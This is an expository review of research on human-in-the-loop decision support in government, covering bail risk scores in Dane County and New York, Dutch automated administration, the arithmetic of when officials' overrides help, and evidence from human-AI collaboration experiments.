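# Human-in-the-loop decision support in government: when human-AI collaboration improves public decisions and when weak institutions limit it

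## Public decisions and the human in the loop

In human-in-the-loop decision support, a program gives a government official a score, recommendation, summary or draft, which the official must consider or approve before anything takes effect. Courts, tax administrations, benefit offices and child protection agencies all handle some cases this way. The official keeps the power to decide, at least formally.

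*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the arrested person may go home on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit money. The judge has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer may mention how long the person has lived in the area, a job or nearby family. In about half of the hearings studied, court staff also gave the judge a printout with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a later court date and one for committing a new crime. The printout also included a yes-or-no flag for violent crime and recommended either a signed promise or a cash deposit. The scores were based on the person's age and criminal history. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

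A judge deciding whether to release a defendant has heard about the defendant's job and family, which a risk formula leaves out. Unlike judges, the formula always gives the same answer for the same record. A judge who sees the formula's result could combine both advantages, but could also follow it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. This leaves three arrangements to compare: human alone, human with AI, and AI alone.

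### Who decides and who only approves

In practice, the arrangements differ by degree. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) distinguishes automation that supplies an input to a human decision, automation whose output stands unless a person overrides it, and automation that makes the final decision, subject only to court review. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants office went through nearly the whole range in a few decades.

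At first its officials decided alone. They knew many of the students, sometimes rang to ask how they were doing, and had a great deal of discretion, meaning legal room to choose between outcomes. This sometimes worked against the students. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Women could get less than men because officials reasoned that they could sew their own clothes. From the mid-1960s computers stored the data and printed the decisions, and each step that the office automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a 1986 law set out the criteria in detail, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

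The button matters because the machine was already making the decisions in practice, even though the official was still formally responsible for every grant. Any legal duty of human review faces this problem. Its effect depends on whether the official has the time, information and authority to override the machine's recommendation.

Bovens and Zouridis describe a move from "street-level" bureaucracy, where officials judge single cases, through "screen-level" to "system-level" bureaucracy, where software applies rules in bulk and staff maintain the software. Discretion passed to the designers and legal specialists who decide what a vague legal term will mean in code, and their choices affect everyone the program covers. Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way in 1990. A camera photographs the number plate, a computer issues the fine, and the first person to look at the case is the prosecutor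 who handles the appeal. Drivers could previously get a fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns the Dutch submit each year, and that they decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. Officials handle the rest, mostly cases of possible fraud or missing data. But these agencies handle many similar cases under detailed law, and the paper makes no such claim about courts, schools or social work.

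### A prediction is not yet a decision

The scores on the Dane County printout are predictions. The formula for the recommendation beneath them also includes factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Data about past defendants cannot determine how much misconduct a county should tolerate.

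Any rule that turns a risk into a yes or a no will make two kinds of error. At a bail hearing, a false positive is a defendant who has to post cash bail but would have returned to court and committed no crime without it. These errors harm the defendants, some of whom cannot pay and wait for trial in jail. A false negative is a defendant who is released on a signed promise to return and then misses court or commits a crime, which harms the court or a victim.

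A little algebra shows what follows. Let *p* be the risk that a defendant will offend if released, and suppose for simplicity that bail would prevent the offence. Bail is then worth imposing when *p* times the cost of a false negative exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, that is, when

*p* > cost of false positive / (cost of false positive + cost of false negative).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 25% if a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, and rises to 90% if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. Two judges can therefore agree about every defendant's risk and still disagree about whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) interpret part of the difference between strict and lenient judges this way in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, and they call the choice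 of threshold normative. In practice, though, the people who build a tool sometimes set its thresholds alone (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*), which leaves a question of public policy to a supplier.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, does not reflect any of this. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time, but it is useless because it identifies none of those who do.

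### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the tool predicts the outcome well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether decisions improve when people use it.

Researchers mostly use AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well pretrial risk scores predict who will miss court. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than guessing but leaves plenty of error.

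Comparing the tool with people is harder because the two work from different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age, charge and criminal history, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* is private information, meaning facts the judge can see but the machine's data do not contain, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, meaning anything that sways the judge without bearing much on the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a study in which Louisiana judges' sentences grew about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. A judge can beat the tool if private information improves the judge's predictions more than noise worsens them, and if the judge also makes reasonable use of the recorded facts.

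A hypothetical example shows why answering yes to one question does not settle the next. Of 100 defendants, a judge working alone misjudges 18 and the tool misjudges 12, so the tool predicts well and does better than the judge. If the judge had made only 10 errors, the tool would have predicted just as well but been less accurate than the judge. The judge, with 18 errors, then sees the tool's output. They disagree about 14 defendants, and the tool is right about 10 of them and the judge about 4. Both are wrong about another 8, so the tool's advice cannot help in those cases.

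A judge who ignores the tool still makes 18 errors. A judge who always follows it makes 12, the same number as if the court let the tool decide alone. If the judge defers to the tool only in the 10 disagreements where it is right, the errors fall to 8. This is called complementarity, which means that a human with AI does better than either would alone. But a judge who defers only in the 4 disagreements where the tool is wrong makes 22 errors, which is worse than having no tool. Those 4 cases look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led the person to reject it.

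So one judge using one tool can make anywhere from 8 to 22 errors, depending on which recommendations the judge overrides. Testing the tool alone cannot show where in that range a court's error count will be. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's error rate was the same with or without the printout.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The example assumed that somebody knows how all 100 defendants would have behaved, but a court finds out whether a person would have returned after release only by releasing them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains that the recorded outcomes (the "labels") therefore depend on what earlier officials decided. Cash bail adds a further complication, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. A defendant who pays goes free with money at stake, and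 one who cannot pay may stay in jail, so neither outcome shows what that person would have done if released on a signature alone.

Evaluators cannot safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and record when judges use private information. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge releases the one whose employer vouches for him and jails the other. If the employer's word was a good sign, the released man's conduct makes the jailed man look safer than he is. An evaluator who assumed the two would behave alike would then credit a tool that recommends releasing both with a harmless release that might have gone badly.

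Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a better method for courts that assign cases to judges at random. Researchers start with a lenient judge's caseload and use the algorithm to select additional people to detain until the detention rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare the remaining crime with the crime under the stricter judge. Because the algorithm only removes people from the released group, the outcomes for everyone still in that group are on record. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude from such exercises that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi survey a wider set of comparisons and call the results mixed, partly because the tools differ so much.

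In the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, staff give the judge the score in some cases and withhold it in others, effectively at random, and defendants do not know which group they are in. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *N* would behave well if released. Without the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 behave well. With the score, the judge again releases 700, of whom 580 behave well. The number of people who had to post bail needlessly is therefore *N* − 560 in the first group and *N* − 580 in the second. Randomisation makes *N* about the same in both groups, so the difference is about 20 whatever the value of *N*. The method can therefore compare the judge's decisions with and without AI. It gives only a range for AI alone, because nobody let the tool decide any cases.

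The same gap opens outside the courts: a tax office that audits only suspicious returns learns very little about the others.

Officials may also have aims beyond the outcome an algorithm predicts. Bail law in many places directs judges to consider mainly whether the defendant will return and whether the public is safe, which is close to what the tools predict. In sentencing, a judge also weighs culpability, remorse and what punishment the crime deserves, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender need not involve a mistaken prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term omitted payoff bias for the error of evaluating officials on one aim when they were pursuing several. They recommend checking whether an algorithm that does better on the predicted outcome also holds up on others that officials may care about, such as violence or racial disparities. In 2021 they found that this was not yet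 standard practice.

### The organisation around the official and the tool

Officials use their tools within an institutional structure, which consists of the rules, capacity, incentives, and means of review and appeal under which they make and carry out decisions. The same official and tool can do well in one structure and badly in another.

Rules fix what an official may decide and on what grounds. Bovens and Zouridis observe that law in if-then form translates easily into software, while law that lists interests for the official to weigh does not. Capacity is the staff, time, data and services an organisation has to make decisions and act on them, and it is usually scarce. Zouridis and colleagues note that fully checking every tax return would take far more people than any tax authority employs. Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose by deciding well, and they affect suppliers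 too. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame many bad tools in American criminal justice on regulation that gives those who build or buy them little reason to test them properly.

Review and appeal give the affected person a way to challenge the result. They can lead to redress, which means correcting a wrong decision and repairing its harm. They can also overturn a legal interpretation built into the software. For example, the designers of the Dutch student grants system wrote their own reading of the travel expenses rules into the program, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

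### What kind of AI the evidence concerns

Most of the field evidence comes from tools much simpler than the language models of 2026. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the risk scores in use around the world are mainly built with conventional statistics. They could find only one working example of more advanced machine learning in this field, at the parole board in Pennsylvania. The weights in the Dane County score appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

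Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government AI into five types: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models, "black-box" models, general-purpose models and agentic systems. In 41% of the papers they reviewed, the conclusions were more general than the system under study could support. The differences between systems matter here because a bail score turns a few recorded facts into a number, while a language model can also read the police officer's account and the lawyer's letter and respond with paragraphs of argument. The model therefore has some of the information that only the judge used to have. How often judges override a six-point score is therefore weak evidence of how often they would override a well-written draft.

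## When an official's corrections improve on the machine's answer

Suppose an official has to decide each case yes or no, and a machine proposes an answer first. The official accepts the answer or overrides it, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Overriding a wrong answer gains one correct decision, and overriding a right answer loses one. Let *r* be the share of all cases that the official overrides, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the machine was wrong. Accuracy then changes by

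*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

The change is positive only if *q* exceeds one half. The number of overrides affects only the size of the gain or loss.

Suppose the machine alone would decide 850 of 1,000 cases correctly and the official alone 800, and the official overrides the machine 200 times. If 130 of those overrides are justified, the pair gains 130 correct decisions and loses 70, ending with 910, more than either alone. If only 60 are justified, it gains 60 and loses 140, ending with 770, fewer than either alone. The pair matches the official at 75 justified overrides and the machine at 100. Between 75 and 100, the machine helps the official, but the agency would do better to let the machine decide. Evaluators who only compare officials with and without the tool would call this a success.

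An official who overrides the machine at every disagreement ends up with the same 800 correct decisions they would have made alone. Suppose the official alone would have been right in 130 of the cases that the machine got wrong. Their total of 800 then implies that they would have been wrong in 180 of the cases that the machine got right (850 + 130 − 180 = 800). Reaching 910 means making all 130 correct overrides and dropping 110 of the 180 mistaken ones.

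### When one error costs more than the other

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold for *q* depends on the direction of the override. Changing the machine's no to a yes prevents a false negative if the official is right and creates a false positive if not. It does more good than harm on average when *q* exceeds the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of both errors, the same ratio that gave the risk threshold for bail. For changing a yes to a no, the two harms swap places in the ratio, so the two thresholds add up to one. If a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive, the thresholds are 1/6 and 5/6. An official who adds a precaution that the machine did not recommend can then be wrong four times out of five and still do more good than harm, while one who removes a precaution has to be right more than five times out of six.

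Data from Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the judge in Dane County departed from the formula's recommendation in about a quarter of the hearings where the judge received a printout, mostly by choosing a signed promise when the formula recommended cash bail. If a court considered a wrongful release five times as bad as needless bail, nearly all of those departures would have to be right to improve on the formula's recommendations.

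### What makes an override right or wrong

An override is most likely to be right when the official knows something that the machine's data lack, such as what an employer says at a bail hearing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat the person and the machine as drawing clues from one pool, and define overlap as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Their medical example shows how much separate clues can help. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the machine each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. A second flag based on separate evidence raises it to 83.1%.

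If a machine's warning rests on evidence the official has already considered, it adds nothing, but people tend to count it anyway. A benefits officer who reads about a claimant's old debts and then sees a high fraud score computed largely from those debts may take the score as confirmation. Amin and colleagues show mathematically that a person who double-counts evidence can decide worse with an informative machine than without it. When the person's and the machine's evidence overlap little, the machine's advice still helps. At moderate overlap, a weak machine does harm and a stronger one helps. At high overlap, one of them should always decide alone, the person if the machine is weak and the machine if it is strong.

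*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. The benchmark was the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The history improved the diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the same image.

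Private information can also mislead. The Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car knew something that no form recorded, but drew a bad conclusion from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's demeanour and the judge's own fatigue as examples of noise, which lowers *q* because it produces objections unrelated to the machine's mistakes. Bias against one group also lowers *q* and concentrates the unjustified overrides on that group. This can happen even when *q* is high overall.

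Finally, officials have to recognize when they know more than the machine. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They showed participants the probability that each was true, calculated from the answers of GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. The radiologists, by contrast, undervalued the AI itself, so training that corrects one group might not help the other.

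### A better machine is harder to correct

Two rates describe how well an official picks overrides: *t*, the share of the machine's errors that the official overrides, and *f*, the share of its correct answers that the official overrides. If the machine's accuracy is *m*, overrides help when *t*(1 − *m*) is greater than *fm*, or

*t*/*f* > *m*/(1 − *m*).

In the successful version of the example, the official overrode 130 of the machine's 150 errors (87%) and 70 of its 850 correct answers (8%). The first rate is about 10.5 times the second, and overrides improve on a machine with 85% accuracy when that ratio is above 5.7.

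If the agency then buys a machine that is right in 950 of the 1,000 cases, the required ratio rises to 19. An official with the same two rates corrects about 43 of the 50 remaining errors but spoils about 78 correct answers. Together they get about 915 cases right, slightly more than the 910 with the old machine but 35 fewer than the new machine alone. The official is as skilled as before but has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. If the machine were 99% accurate, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

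The official also has to override less often. If the machine makes only 50 errors in 1,000 cases, at least 150 of 200 overrides would be unjustified, however skilled the official.

The rates may change as the machine improves. A better machine may stop making mistakes that the recorded facts could have prevented. The remaining errors may then be those where private information matters, and an official may recognise those more easily. But in the model of Amin and colleagues, if the machine keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the machine eventually does best alone. The model assumes that overlap stays constant as the machine improves. They note that this assumption fails if the machine gains access to new kinds of evidence, as happens when an agency replaces a risk score with a language model that reads the file.

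### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and humans working with AI. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations.

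On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In the worked example, this corresponds to between 75 and 100 justified overrides. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection gave people the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting its every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Part of the split may also arise because a weaker machine makes more errors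 for people to correct and gives fewer correct answers for them to wrongly override.

The type of task mattered too. There were losses when the task was to choose between set options, as in bail or benefits decisions (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant (*g* = 0.19).

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update limited to generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, the overall pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes,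 because most researchers still do not measure the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

The 2024 finding that AI helps when people are the stronger party looks weaker in the update, where adding generative AI in such cases brought no wide gain over people alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, a design that only three of the 106 earlier experiments had tried. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

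Neither meta-analysis reveals much about any particular public office, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were students or online workers with no case file, no claimant in front of them and little private information. There is little evidence from benefits work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

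### Testing whether officials add information

An agency can use its own records to test whether its officials know something the machine doesn't, even if they are less accurate than the machine. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that pairs cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so. It then swaps the official's two decisions within randomly chosen pairs, counts the errors, and repeats this many times. If the official used only the recorded facts, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions almost always do better, the official must have known something that was not recorded.

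They tried the test on 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals have a standard risk score for such patients, computed from nine facts. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A decision counted as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who went on to need urgent treatment, die or return within 30 days, or sent home a patient who did none of these. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have missed hardly any more of the serious cases than the doctors did.

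But the doctors did have extra information. No algorithm using only the nine facts could tell apart two patients with identical scores on all of them. Among 1,000 such pairs, there were 44 in which the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44.

The result shows that a combination could beat the score, but not that doctors who see the score would achieve this. The test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, so it does not apply directly to bail, where detention prevents the conduct the judge is trying to predict.

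Officials can pass the test and still not improve the decision. Suppose a machine puts a claimant's risk of an overpayment at 30%, and a caseworker's private information would change the estimate to either 20% or 45%. The estimate improves in both cases. An agency that investigates only above 50% would still leave the claimant alone, but one that investigates above 40% would act if the estimate rose to 45%. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this argument in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, and prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the machine's decision after learning what the person knows.

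They tested the difference with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists reading for five conditions, which made 25 combinations of reader and condition. When false positives and false negatives were equally bad and the threshold was 1/2, a reader tended to add more to the decision in the cases where that reader added more to the prediction (a correlation of 0.48, averaged over the 25 combinations). With the same readers and images, treating a false positive as five times as bad as a false negative raised the threshold to 5/6, where the model placed few patients. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the reader's information then had no estimated value for the decision.

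### Which cases to send to a person

If officials improve some decisions and worsen others, an agency can automate the ones they worsen and leave the rest to people. The simplest rule divides cases by how certain the machine is. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the 50% expected from the AI alone. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better to copy it. The best rule therefore automated those cases and gave people the uncertain ones.

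| Arrangement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People see the AI's estimate and decide every case | 73.5% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

The results of a second experiment with new participants were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions it tested. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The radiology experiment led to a similar recommendation to give most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

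Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. But their participants had little information beyond what they could find in a web search. An official who has interviewed the claimant may have more to add.

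The machine's certainty is an imperfect guide to when an official should correct it. Its estimates can be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the people it rates at 90% do reoffend, while an official could still pick out many of the other 10%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that the machine's and the official's predictions alone are not enough, in general, to tell which of them is better at which cases. To find out, an agency needs cases for which it has the machine's answer, the official's own answer and the outcome, but in government the outcome is often missing.

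With such records, an agency could use the method in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024). The method sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict which cases will have the outcome. It then checks whether human judgment predicts the outcome within each group, and uses that judgment only where it does. In one X-ray task, the algorithms were at least as good as the doctors on average, but the doctors' judgment still improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

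Staff time limits how many cases people can review, so the agency also needs an order of priority. If both kinds of error are equally serious, it makes sense to start with the most uncertain cases. Otherwise, it makes more sense to start with the cases closest to the threshold implied by how serious each error is, whether that is 1/6 or 5/6. Shah and colleagues found that predicting what the reader would say, and whether it would change the decision, worked better than this rule where such changes were common. Where they were rare, the simpler rule did about as well.

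The order of review could matter a great deal for food benefits in the United States. From October 2027, states that pay out the wrong amount too often will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Many already use risk models to choose which cases an experienced reviewer should check. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used federal audit data to simulate an alternative in which a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. In the simulation, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as this combination.

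The ratio depends heavily on assumptions about a system that nobody has yet tested in this role. In the simulation, 80% of flags are real errors, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on a real error corrects it 80% of the time. Without flags, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of the file, often where there is no error, and corrects half of the errors that exist. Chohlas-Wood found that the advantage persisted when these figures varied widely. A language model cannot flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it. That household may still rank near the top by risk score, which gives a reviewer a reason to look.

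## Judges who receive risk scores

Much of the hope for risk scores in court comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on the records of New York City defendants and ranked the defendants by predicted risk. They estimated that jailing people strictly in that order could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The paper refers to missed court dates as "crime", and uses this measure because New York law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would return.

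The simulation compares AI alone with human alone. No judge in it sees a score or has the chance to override one.

### Mistakes by judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels by adding detentions to a lenient judge's caseload and comparing the result with a stricter judge's. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers would use the algorithm to pick the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than under the strict judge.

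But this comparison only shows what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge does. Cutting the jail population by 41.9% means releasing people whom judges jailed. Their behaviour was estimated in the simulation from that of released defendants with similar records, so the result is too optimistic if the judges made good use of information that isn't in the records.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges' main problem is treating noise as useful information.

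The simulation also does not show what the judges were trying to achieve. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have accepted it because jail would cost the person a job. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) offers a test for mistakes that a judge's preferences cannot explain. Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court before, and half of them miss it again. If the judge releases only people below some threshold of risk, that threshold must be at least 50%. The same judge jails some defendants with better records. Other judges released many similar people, whose behaviour implies that at most 35% of the jailed group would have missed court, so the threshold must be at most 35%. No threshold meets both conditions, so the judge has misjudged the risk of at least one group.

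The argument assumes that the judge tolerates the same risk from both groups. If that assumption holds, at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes about risk. The true share may be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that produce a contradiction. Rambachan estimates that an algorithm would improve on judges in the decisions where these mistakes occur. This is a narrower conclusion than the simulation seemed to support, and it doesn't justify replacing every judge in every case.

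### The trial in Dane County

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a score helps a judge who remains free to ignore it. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the PSA's developers wanted a score that needed no interview with the defendant and would work anywhere in the United States. It uses the defendant's age, current charge, and criminal history, such as past convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Each factor carries points, which are added up to produce the scores and the violence flag on the judge's printout.

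The scoring is the same everywhere, but each county writes its own Decision Making Framework, the formula that uses the scores to recommend either a signed promise to appear in court or cash bail.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the printout to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer if the case number was even, and to nobody if it was odd. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes, but the printout got more attention than most decision aids get. The judge often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from it, and a member of staff often spoke up if a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning it.

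In the 2025 version of their study, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 hearings from the first year of the trial, one per defendant. Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so hearings where the judge saw it can be compared with those where the judge did not.

| Formula's recommendation and judge's decision | Without printout (943 hearings) | With printout (948 hearings) |
|---|---|---|
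| Both chose a signed promise | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Formula recommended bail, judge chose a signed promise | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Formula recommended a signed promise, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of hearings without the printout and 75.5% with it, a rise of about 5.6 percentage points. Both groups had 705 signed promises, so the printout changed who received one but hardly changed the total.

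These changes did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured false positives and false negatives for new crimes. The differences in each and in their total were too small to distinguish from chance.

They call these estimates relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. Imai and colleagues published the underlying counts for a slightly earlier version of the data. A simple calculation from those counts gives an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, plus or minus about 7 points. If the printout only brought 5.6% of decisions into line with the formula, and every one of those changes was right, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is still less than the margin of error.

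The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), makes a large benefit seem less likely. It uses data from all 30 months and follows defendants for two years. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% were released on a signed promise with the printout and 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But among all defendants, 28% of the printout group were arrested or cited for a new crime, compared with 27% of the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

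### How the formula would have done alone

The trial gives only a range for how well the formula performs alone. When the formula and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

In the group without printouts, there were 195 hearings in which the formula recommended bail and the judge chose a signed promise. Researchers can see how those defendants behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of them committed a new crime. Following the formula would then have avoided 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives. In another 89 hearings, the judge required bail and the formula recommended a signed promise. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail, so the calculation has to cover the full range, from none of them committing a new crime to all of them doing so.

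If all 89 would have behaved well, the formula would have avoided 89 of the judge's false positives. It would still have made 46 more false positives than the judge (135 − 89), but 14 fewer errors in total. If all 89 would have committed crimes, it would have made 135 more false positives and 164 more errors in total. On these numbers, the formula certainly requires needless bail more often than the judge, but it could make slightly fewer errors in total or many more.

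Randomisation narrows the range because it makes the two groups alike, so researchers can apply what they learn from one group to both. When the printout was available, the judge followed more of the formula's recommendations for a signed promise, so researchers can see how more of the defendants with that recommendation behaved.

The real results followed the same pattern. The formula alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives. Its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but the estimated range for all defendants was too wide to show which made more errors overall.

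The comparison therefore depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge alone was preferable to the formula if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after release. Under the threshold rule for bail, someone who weighed the errors at 1.78 to 1 would require bail only when the risk of a new crime exceeded 64%. At lower ratios, the data do not show which was better, and they do not show that the formula was better at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

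They also searched for cases in which the judge would benefit from seeing the printout. The best simple rule was to provide the printout only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

In a further test, Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, chose between release and bail. It required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. This result is little evidence about the language models of late 2026. The test also didn't use all that even Llama 3 could do, because the model was given only the few facts that the PSA uses, without the police officer's account or anything the defence lawyer said.

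### One commissioner's decisions

The trial covered thousands of hearings but very few decision-makers. The "judge" was a court commissioner, and Greiner and colleagues report that one man conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings. The results therefore show how he used the printout, and other judges might have used it better or worse.

He told the researchers that he began with the score for missed court dates and the record behind it, then checked whether the defendant had another case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know, and then looked at the score for new crimes. He said he paid little attention to the violence flag and was sceptical of the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence.

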